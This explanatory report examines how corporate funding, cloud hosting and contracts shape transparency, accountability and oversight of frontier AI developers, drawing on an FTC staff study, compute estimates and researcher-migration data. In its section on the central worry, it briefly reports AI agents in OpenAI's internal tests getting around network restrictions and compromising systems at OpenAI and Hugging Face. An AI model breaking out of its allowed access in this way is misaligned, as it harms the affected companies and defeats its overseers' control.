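# Corporate funding and hosting of frontier AI: effects on transparency, accountability and oversight

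## What does it mean for one company to fund and host a powerful AI system?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the research that produces them. Companies build almost all of these models. They pay for the work with other companies' investments or with profits from older businesses, and run the models in data centres owned by a small number of firms. Some companies fund, build and run their models themselves, while others divide these tasks with other firms by contract. This division affects who knows what a system can do, who is accountable for it and who could stop it.

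### How companies make and run a frontier model

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers feed it text, code and images cut into small pieces called tokens. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each prediction the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Meta trained Llama 3, a model it released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection regulator, estimates that this is roughly the text of 112 million novels.

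Developers then fine-tune the model. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question, and further training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more answers like the ones they preferred. Once the model is in use, chips calculate a reply to each question from the finished weights, a step engineers call inference.

Every stage needs compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. The chips do huge numbers of calculations in parallel and must exchange results quickly, so they need data centres with special networking, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, almost four times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Less than a third of that went on serving customers.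 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives an estimate of at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without the developer's help. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can run it with no connection to Meta's servers, according to Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), a Czech report on the release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers that they or their partners control and sell only the outputs, so a customer can query a model but cannot copy it, inspect its weights or rerun its training.

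Power over a frontier model comes from money, compute, weights and staff. Whoever controls the money can decide whether the next training run starts. The owner of the data centre can, as a last resort, switch the machines off, even if it has no say in the research. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer, but still needs compute. Staff know how to turn the other three into a working system. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired leading people from a smaller AI company (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively) and licensed its technology, which gave them much of what made those companies valuable without buying them.

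### Sponsor, host, developer and overseer

The sponsor supplies much of the money or computing, as an investor, a parent company or a donor. The host, often a cloud provider that rents out computing over a network, owns or operates the data centres where the model is trained, stored or run. The developer trains the model and decides who may use it and for what. The overseer can check the developer's work and change it. This role can be filled by a board of directors, a regulator, a court or a funding agency. An outside tester who may examine the work and publish findings, but cannot change anything, fills only part of it.

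A single firm can hold different roles in different projects. Google owns a laboratory that builds frontier models, and it also invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power, sells its models and competes with it. Anthropic describes the large cloud providers as “investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors” in the documents for its stock-market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. SpaceX, the rocket company, trains its own model, Grok, and rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, as IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reports. A host that has invested in a developer wants it to grow, while a host that competes with the developer may not. Neither motive has much to do with whether the model is safe, so it would be a mistake to count every outside company in a project as an overseer.

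### Transparency, accountability and oversight

Transparency means that outsiders can see what a developer does. Accountability means that someone must answer for it, with consequences if the answer is bad. Oversight means that someone else can check the work and change it.

Transparency, accountability and oversight can each exist without the other two. Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, trains a model that designs industrial chemicals, and in testing the model produces a usable recipe for a poison. If Larkfield publishes the full result and releases the model the next day, there is transparency because everyone can read about the danger, but nobody at Larkfield faces consequences for the decision and nobody outside could have delayed it. If Larkfield releases the model but keeps the result secret, and a court can make it compensate anyone the poison harms, there is accountability after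 the fact, but the public knew nothing and no one could intervene beforehand. If a government inspector reads the secret result and blocks the release, there is oversight, but the public never learns of the danger and nobody is held responsible for building the model.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction, arguing that a record of who decided what gives answerability, but that this becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to correction or sanction. For control, the paper requires that identifiable people be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it while that still makes a difference, and that they answer for failing to do so. Outside evaluators of frontier models don't meet this standard, it argues, because they can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

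### Five arrangements

Companies, universities and governments combine the four roles in five main ways. Public law applies to all five, so the last column lists only parties with a specific part in the project.

| Arrangement | Sponsor | Host | Developer | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory wholly owned by its sponsor: Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent | Google | Google DeepMind | Alphabet's executives and board |
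| One dominant investor that is also the only host: OpenAI with Microsoft from 2019 | Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI | OpenAI's board; Microsoft in part, through its contract |
| Several sponsors and hosts: Anthropic | Amazon, Google and other investors | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Anthropic | Anthropic's board |
| Several sponsors and hosts: OpenAI in 2026 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Microsoft and other investors | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave, Google | OpenAI | OpenAI's board, which a non-profit foundation appoints |
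| University project paid for by a company | The company | The university, or the company's own cloud | University researchers | The university; the company as far as the contract allows |
| Publicly funded project | A government | A public computing centre, or a cloud provider under contract | A university, public institute or contractor | The funding agency, public auditors and the legislature |

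Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and Google DeepMind now builds Google's Gemini models. Because one corporate group provides the money, owns the machines and employs the researchers, senior management can settle disputes between the teams that fund, host and build the models internally.

OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, were separate companies linked by a contract. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft (2023) still described its cloud service, Azure, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when the two extended the partnership. OpenAI made its own research decisions, but it relied on Microsoft for both funding and computing power.

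OpenAI has since spread that dependence across several investors and cloud providers. When it closed a $122 billion funding round in March, OpenAI (2026) named Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as the anchor investors and listed five cloud providers. Microsoft also took part in the round again. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to its technology would no longer be exclusive, although Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and a major shareholder. In October, OpenAI agreed to sell its models through Google's cloud as well, according to KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*.

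Anthropic's two largest hosts, Amazon and Google, have also invested about $18 billion and about $23 billion in the company, respectively. The public has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since 19 November 2026, but public shareholders cannot outvote its founders or the trust that elects four of its seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

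University and publicly funded projects bring in people with other aims. Academics usually want to publish, and funding agencies have to justify their spending to a legislature. But the large technology firms may still host these projects. In *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* (MIT Technology Review, 2023), Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker pointed out that many open-source AI projects ran on computing credits or similar deals from the same few companies. A university that spends a public grant on computing rented from one of these companies has a public sponsor but still a corporate host.

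Two other large developers resemble Google DeepMind. SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. The business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* reports that SpaceX's share structure gives Musk a clear majority of the votes. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports that Meta develops its models in-house and expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. It also reports that Meta plans new non-voting shares, which will help fund its expansion while keeping its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in control.

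### The central worry

Kak, Myers West and Whittaker stated the worry early and bluntly in MIT Technology Review: “those with the money make the rules.” A fuller version concerns a company that funds, hosts and develops its own AI system, and whose only effective overseers are its own executives and directors.

1. Outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them about what its system can do and how it uses the system.
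2. No outsider has the standing to demand more, because the positions that carry such a right (major investor, host, contract partner, director) all lie inside the company.
3. No outsider has the power to stop the work, because the company holds the money, the compute, the staff and the weights.
4. The insiders who do have information and power also have strong reasons to carry on, such as their pay, their shares and their fear of falling behind rivals.
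5. An objection succeeds only when somebody has the information, the standing and the power to make it, and is willing to.
6. So if the company makes a dangerous decision about a powerful system, there may be nobody in a position to correct it.

No company fits this description exactly, because courts and regulators have some power over all of them. How closely a company fits is an empirical question, and each premise could turn out to be too strong.

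The claim about information would be weaker if independent assessors regularly saw unreleased models and published findings that the company disliked, or if laws forced disclosure and protected staff who report problems. Serious incidents that outsiders learned about late, or only because the company chose to tell them, would support it. An incident at OpenAI complicates the claim, because for a time the company lacked the information too. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of its own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A duty to disclose would not solve this problem, because a company cannot report what nobody inside it has understood.

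The premise that outsiders lack standing to demand answers already has a partial counterexample. In January 2024 the FTC used its legal powers to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to answer questions about their partnerships, including non-public terms, and it got answers. FTC staff published their findings a year later, but with confidential details aggregated or anonymised. The orders dealt with deals between companies, so they left out the laboratory that Google owns outright, although the law lets the FTC ask about a company's business much more widely. The premise would be much weaker if statutes gave regulators a routine right to such answers about the models themselves. It is supported by cases where shareholders own much of a company and still cannot outvote its founders.

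In principle, splitting the roles among several companies limits the developer's power. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be costly and slow, according to Hindustan Times, so it would have to take a threat from one of its main hosts seriously. An outside sponsor may also learn a good deal about the developer. FTC staff found that cloud partners could get technical and business information that was unavailable to others. It is much less clear whether such a partner would ever use its position for safety reasons, since Amazon and Google profit when Anthropic grows, and SpaceX earns billions in rent from it. A documented case of a host or investor holding back a model because it was dangerous would show that dividing the roles creates a real check. If partners use their rights only to protect their revenue, the division does little for anyone else. Publishing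 the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because it ends the developer's monopoly on running the model but leaves nobody able to stop it, since the copies can't be recalled.

The premise about insiders' motives is the hardest to test from outside. It would look weaker if boards had a record of overruling executives on safety, or if companies had repeatedly delayed profitable releases when no rival or regulator forced them to. Evidence that company funding changed what researchers study, or kept unwelcome results from being published, would make it look stronger. Whitehead is pessimistic, arguing that these companies now depend on the good intentions of a few founders. That may be unfair to some founders, but outsiders cannot inspect their intentions.

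An objection may also not need all three things at once. Bad publicity, lost customers or staff threatening to resign can move a company even when the objectors have no legal right to make it act. Conversely, a legal right may not be enough. OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But Microsoft, then OpenAI's main sponsor and host, backed Altman and offered jobs to employees who wanted to leave, and he soon returned as chief executive.

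## Why did frontier research move onto company sites, and what changed when it did?

Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023 was credible partly because Microsoft owned the computers they would need. A decade earlier, a university could still supply most of what leading AI research required. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built an image-recognition system called AlexNet. They trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. It won the field's best-known contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of AI.

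### The size of the shift

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities together produced five, academia alone produced one, and other kinds of organisation produced two. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

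The count comes from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its staff pick models by hand, looking for advances on the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. The list is incomplete, and the totals change as Epoch AI adds new and older models. The full chapter, based on the database as it stood on 12 February 2026, lists 50 models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, while the web summary from Stanford HAI lists 59 and 35. The selection also favours large models, because setting a record usually takes a lot of compute. A useful but small university model for detecting crop disease would probably not qualify. So the count is good evidence that companies build the record-setting models, but it doesn't reliably show where people do AI research in general. Even among the notable models, Tsinghua University contributed to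 four and the University of Illinois to three, mostly in joint work.

An older measure shows the same trend. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of each year's largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Ownership of compute is concentrated too, although the owners and the leading developers are not all the same companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity that five leading developers use, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

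| Developer | Estimated compute in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

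The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI puts the operational world total at roughly 16 million in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the five probably used less than half of it. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and cloud customers' own work. The five may not stay below half. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration and notes that chip production might not keep up.

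The imbalance in capital is even greater. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, whereas federal contracts and grants for AI totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round alone raised $122 billion, more than two-fifths of the 2025 private total. Only part of that money was venture capital in the usual sense, because the anchor investors included Amazon and Nvidia, which sell OpenAI computing power or chips. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November then raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), or about four times the federal total for 2013 to 2024.

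### Why the researchers went

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) describes companies as having the compute, large collections of data and skilled staff that modern AI research needs. Each of these resources helps a company acquire the other two.

Compute is the most visible reason frontier research moved onto company sites. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That is less than outsiders had estimated, but 10^26 operations would still take one H100 almost 8,000 years at a realistic rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A university cluster of 300 such chips would need 26 years, and a company with 30,000 of them would need about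 three months.

The final training run is also only part of the cost. Researchers first try many ideas at smaller scale, and most fail. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. No university has a budget that large. Professors can win time on public supercomputers, but they usually get a fixed allocation for a project described in advance, which suits a planned calculation better than trial and error.

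Companies have a larger advantage in data than they used to. Anyone could collect text from the public web, and researchers at universities and companies used many of the same collections. Stanford HAI reports that firms have turned increasingly to private sources as the supply of openly available text has shrunk. Amazon licensed content from the New York Times in May 2025, and Meta was reportedly in talks with news organisations by the middle of that year. A company with a popular product can also learn from what its users ask and where the model fails. But private data is probably a weaker cause of research moving to companies than compute. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly documented model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4, and Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of its data for results comparable to Grok 4's on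 several tests. "Comparable" overstates the result on at least one of them, a 2025 high-school mathematics contest on which Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and the four company models shown beside it scored between 91% and 96%.

Pay differed early on between the two kinds of employer. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, a figure that is public because OpenAI was then a non-profit and had to publish its tax return. By 2025, according to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg was offering top researchers enormous pay packages and promising them compute. For many researchers, compute may matter as much as salary, because studying very large models requires it.

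Companies could also hire a whole group at once. After their success with AlexNet, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed DNNresearch, a company with no products and no other employees. Google bought it at auction in March 2013, reportedly for $44 million, and Hinton then divided his time between Google and his university. In early 2015 Uber announced a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University to develop self-driving cars. Within months it had hired about 40 people from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, including senior researchers. Later that year Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and fellowships. The money could pay for new people, but building a working team takes years. When Uber gave up on developing its own self-driving cars in 2020, it sold the unit to another company, Aurora.

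Two studies suggest that these cases are part of a wider movement of researchers into industry. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracked researchers' careers through the affiliations on their papers and found a growing net flow from universities to companies, above all from elite universities to firms such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers in deep learning (the method behind AlexNet and today's language models) and the most cited researchers were more likely to leave. A quarter of AI researchers at five top-ranked institutions moved to industry, according to the study's figure as reported by Gnewuch and Ruas. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70% of people with new doctorates in AI went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

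The effect of the move on researchers' work is harder to establish. Jurowetzki and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who stayed, and found that citations to the movers' work rose at first and then declined the longer they spent in industry. They read this as knowledge becoming private, but it could also be that people who join companies spend more of their time on products and less on papers. Citation data can't show whether a company suppressed a result or nobody had time to write it up. Either way, the effect is much the same for an outsider who wants to know what the company has learned.

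### What governs a university project and a company project

A researcher who moved from a university laboratory to a company came under different rules. The table shows the rules that usually apply in the United States.

| Check | University project | Company project |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Researchers normally decide; many universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto a paper | The employer decides |
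| Grant conditions | Progress reports, data plans, audits and inquiries into misconduct | None on privately funded work, apart from terms agreed with investors |
| Public-records law | Covers state universities, with exemptions; mostly does not cover private ones | Does not cover companies directly |
| Ethics review | Compulsory for federally funded research on people | Mostly voluntary |
| Job protection | Tenure protects senior academics | The employer can usually dismiss staff at will |
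| Trade secrecy | Weak, because the work is meant for publication | Strong, because protection ends if the secret gets out |
| Pay | Mostly salary, whatever the project's commercial value | Often includes shares, which gain value if the products succeed |

The difference shows most clearly in publication. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count, 80 were released without their training code, so outsiders could not rerun the training to check the published account. Companies have legal as well as commercial reasons for secrecy. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that publishes a valuable method gives up that protection. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that releasing the company's training figures in December 2026 would put it at some disadvantage to its competitors, but said that the subject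 had become too important to keep private, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. That disclosure depended on Anthropic's judgment, whereas a university team would ordinarily have included its methods in its paper.

Companies can have safety reasons for secrecy as well as commercial ones, and outsiders cannot easily tell which apply. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR internal data and interviews with staff, and then redacted a good deal of the report. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. Both may well be true. A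 university would have less commercial need for secrecy, but it would face the same safety concern if it made the same discovery.

Public-records laws gave outsiders only limited access to university research. Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are private, so a journalist could not have used a state records law to obtain most of their internal documents even when the research was there. State universities are subject to these laws, but many states exempt unpublished research. Federal grant conditions apply more widely because they also cover private universities that receive the money. An agency can ask how its grant was used, and it can stop paying. But it mostly checks whether the researchers did the promised work, accounted for the money and reported their results honestly, and a dangerous project can meet all of those requirements.

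Ethics review, as designed, is unlikely to catch a dangerous model, although it is the check people most often expect to do so. Under the main federal regulation, the Common Rule, a review board examines research that involves living people or identifiable information about them. Training a model on public text generally does not qualify. When boards weigh risks, the regulation also requires them to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the study's findings. A board could therefore review a survey of students who use a chatbot without ever reviewing the project that trained the chatbot in chemistry.

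Moving research on people to a company could take it outside a university's ethics review. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds to test whether cheerful or gloomy posts changed what they wrote. Academics at Cornell University helped design the study and write it up. Cornell's review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The board would have had to consider the same study if Cornell had run it.

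Some institutions have tried to review research for wider harms. In 2020 Stanford began an Ethics and Society Review, which requires researchers seeking certain AI grants to describe the risks their project poses to society, and how they will reduce them, before they receive the money. This is closer to the kind of review a frontier model would need, but it covers only grants from programmes that choose to take part. The large AI companies test whether new models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most universities have no equivalent. The move to companies may therefore have brought more testing for dangerous capabilities, but the company usually sets the standard, runs the test and decides what to do about the result.

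Unlike all of these, tenure protects a person who objects, and it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the problem. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said that he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, and that Google had acted responsibly. A tenured professor would not normally have to resign to speak freely. But tenure covers a minority of the people in a university laboratory. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and staff engineers depend on a supervisor or a contract, much as company employees do. Many of the people Uber hired in Pittsburgh were engineers on the centre's staff.

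Pay in shares, by contrast, discourages employees from delaying a release, since a delay may reduce the value of their own savings. University researchers can have similar conflicts. DNNresearch began as a university group with something to sell, and many professors own shares in companies they have founded or advise. But a university will normally ask its researchers to declare such interests, and it can move a conflicted professor off a project. At a frontier developer, nearly everyone with authority over the project may hold shares in the company, so there may be no unconflicted colleague who can make the decision instead.

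None of these university checks would reliably have stopped a dangerous model. Publishing weights and code might even have made things worse, because a laboratory could not recall them afterwards. But universities did have more people who knew how the work was done and could discuss it publicly without losing their jobs. Listing on a stock exchange restores a little of that openness. Anthropic's filing for investors showed how much the company had spent on compute in the first half of 2026, and a private university would not have had to publish an equivalent figure. However, securities law requires companies to disclose what investors need to know, which differs from what people affected by the system might want to know.

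### Whether compute makes concentration inevitable

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the developer with the most chips does not always build the best model, so competition may not be limited to a few companies or governments. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting capability out of the same machines, had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Some of the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier.

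Kaplan's comparison of past models shows how much a model can improve without a better base model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards success. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese-language summary of Kaplan's article.

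Kaplan's statement about operations covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest ones may have used more. Vladimir Nesov pointed this out on the forum LessWrong, in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), and suggested that the most capable Claude models, Mythos and Fable, might be the exceptions. If he is right, we can learn less from the cheaper models about what it takes to lead.

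There is a deeper difficulty, which is that researchers need compute to find the better methods. Kaplan himself calls compute “perhaps the most important resource” for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, taken from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, to show how the two inputs combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

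Labour here includes work done by AI. If a university had researchers as good and as numerous as a company's, but a hundredth of the compute for experiments, it would progress at roughly an eighth of the company's speed, since 0.01^0.45 is about 0.13. The exponents are assumptions, and different ones would change this result. But the model explains how Kaplan can say both that algorithms drove the gains and that compute remains so important. In the model, talent alone cannot make up for a university's shortage of chips, although having a hundredth of the compute slows progress by much less than a factor of a hundred.

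Following frontier AI research is easier than leading it. The best models with published weights come mostly from Chinese companies, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind American AI. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models or adopting proven methods. United Nations University reports a 3.3% performance gap between the top closed and top open models in 2025, after the gap had almost closed the year before. Anthropic argues that a shortage of compute stops Chinese laboratories from keeping up unaided. Anthropic has a stake in that explanation because it competes with those laboratories and wants tighter export controls, but ChinaTalk's estimate of a longer lag without American work to follow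 lends it some support.

This kind of catching up spreads capability among more companies without returning it to universities. Alibaba and DeepSeek are companies with their own investors and secrets. A university can download their published weights and study them, which is better than querying a model through someone else's website. But it still learns about the frontier some months late, and only about the models that developers choose to release.

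The price of a single training run is not an absolute barrier either. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on one H100, or 2,300 hours on 30,000 of them. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the run costs roughly $200 million, which is large for a research grant but less than half a percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A government could pay that, and some already fund public computing centres. Knowledge of what to run would be harder to obtain, because the people who gained it through thousands of earlier experiments mostly work for companies that don't let them publish it.

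## What does a sponsor get in return for its money and computers?

A company that sponsors a frontier developer can get some of that unpublished knowledge by contract. The fullest public account of such contracts is an FTC staff study from January 2025, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. By then Microsoft had reportedly put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic.

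FTC staff read contracts and internal papers, such as strategy documents and board notes, that the five companies supplied up to September 2024. They also used public information up to January 2025. They did not gather evidence from rival cloud providers or smaller developers, and they made no finding about whether anyone had broken the law. The published version blacks out many passages and often attributes a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it, so readers often can't tell which sponsor had a particular right. A term in one deal may not appear in the other two.

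FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported part of the report but dissented from the section on how the partnerships might affect competition (Holyoak, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*). She valued the report's detail on the contracts, which she thought left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI products. She also raised a possibility the staff had not examined, that business agreements might restrict what people can say or see through AI products. Her dissent is mainly about the contracts' possible effects, so it does little to weaken the report's description of their terms.

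### What the contracts gave the sponsors

All three sponsors gained financially if their partner did well. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's profits up to a reported cap of $92 billion. Internal documents confirmed that more than one partnership also shared revenue. According to press reports, this included revenue from the developer's own API, the interface through which customers' software sends questions to a model. These rights give a sponsor a reason to want growth but no say in how the developer achieves it, though a shareholder without a vote can still complain or sell. The staff found that some of the companies had considered having a sponsor buy its partner outright, which would give the sponsor control.

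At least one contract let the sponsor's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the sponsor advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and the investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. When Microsoft gave up the observer's seat, a spokesperson said that it would still receive information from OpenAI and that regular meetings would cover safety and security. Advance notice gives a sponsor time to object, which the public does not have, but the developer can go ahead despite the objection. Microsoft had no vote on the decision when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023.

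Exclusivity and parity terms affect where and when a developer can sell. Exclusivity means that the developer may use only the sponsor's cloud. Parity means that the sponsor's cloud gets the same models as the developer's own service, at the same time and with comparable features or prices. In at least one case, parity stopped the developer from releasing a new model itself before offering it on the sponsor's cloud. A sponsor with this right can influence when a model is released, and might delay the release if its cloud isn't ready. But the right exists to protect the sponsor's sales, and doesn't let the sponsor block a model that it thinks is dangerous if the developer wants to sell it.

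Access to intellectual property is probably the most powerful term in the study, because it can outlast the relationship. More than one partnership gave the sponsor access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, and in some cases the sponsor could also test that technology or sell products based on it. One sponsor described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive, and at least one sponsor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." If he was right, OpenAI could not have taken its technology out of use on its own. Microsoft's licence did not, however, let it tell OpenAI what to build next.

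Sponsors also got information through employees who worked on a partner's teams. At least one partnership let employees of one company join the other's teams and spend most of their time there. One of the five companies called such employees the main way of transferring information about technology. Engineers who work this closely with a partner can learn things that never reach a formal report, such as which experiments failed. But these engineers were there to make products work, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they had a duty to report a danger to anyone outside the two companies.

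Sponsors also received financial and usage data. At least one saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers, and one described its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. Such data help a cloud provider decide where to build and which chips to design. All three sponsors also develop their own models, so the data could help them compete with their partners. The data are much less useful for judging whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The FTC staff left open how each company passes information between its cloud, investment and AI teams, so it isn't clear how much of what a sponsor learns reaches the people who could compete with the developer, or the people who could recognise a safety problem.

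None of the terms the staff described publicly gives sponsors the right to block a release on safety grounds. The blacked-out passages could contain one that does, but nothing in the surrounding text suggests it. The sponsors bought early knowledge, a share of the gains and a claim on the technology, all of which are worth more if the developer continues its work.

### How money travels in a circle

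The contracts also required the developers to spend large sums on their sponsors' cloud services. FTC staff call this circular spending, since much of the sponsor's investment comes back to it as sales. An example uses figures close to those for Amazon and Anthropic in 2024. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had publicly committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment that came with the second half of the investment. The example also uses an illustrative 50% margin for the sponsor on cloud services, because the real margin is confidential.

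1. The sponsor pays the developer $8 billion and receives a financial stake.
2. The developer pays the sponsor $4 billion for computing.
3. The sponsor spends $2 billion to provide that computing.
4. The sponsor's net outlay is $8 billion − $4 billion + $2 billion = $6 billion.

The sponsor's net outlay is its investment minus its profit margin times the developer's computing commitment. For an $8 billion investment and a $4 billion commitment, that is $6 billion at a 50% margin and $6.8 billion at a 30% margin. The developer gets $4 billion in cash for salaries and everything else, plus $4 billion worth of computing. The sponsor gets $4 billion in extra sales and a stake in the developer. At the 50% margin, the sponsor recovers a quarter of its investment and loses the rest if the stake becomes worthless, so it is an exaggeration to say that companies simply get their own money back in these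 deals.

Even that quarter depends on the sponsor having computing to spare. One cloud provider wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed AI chips. A provider in that position could have sold the same hours to someone else. At the same price, it would have earned the $2 billion anyway, so the investment would really cost it the full $8 billion. Discounts reduce the benefit further, and the staff found that some partners received much larger discounts than certain publicly advertised ones. But one provider said it faced limited risk in building for a developer that might fail, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally.

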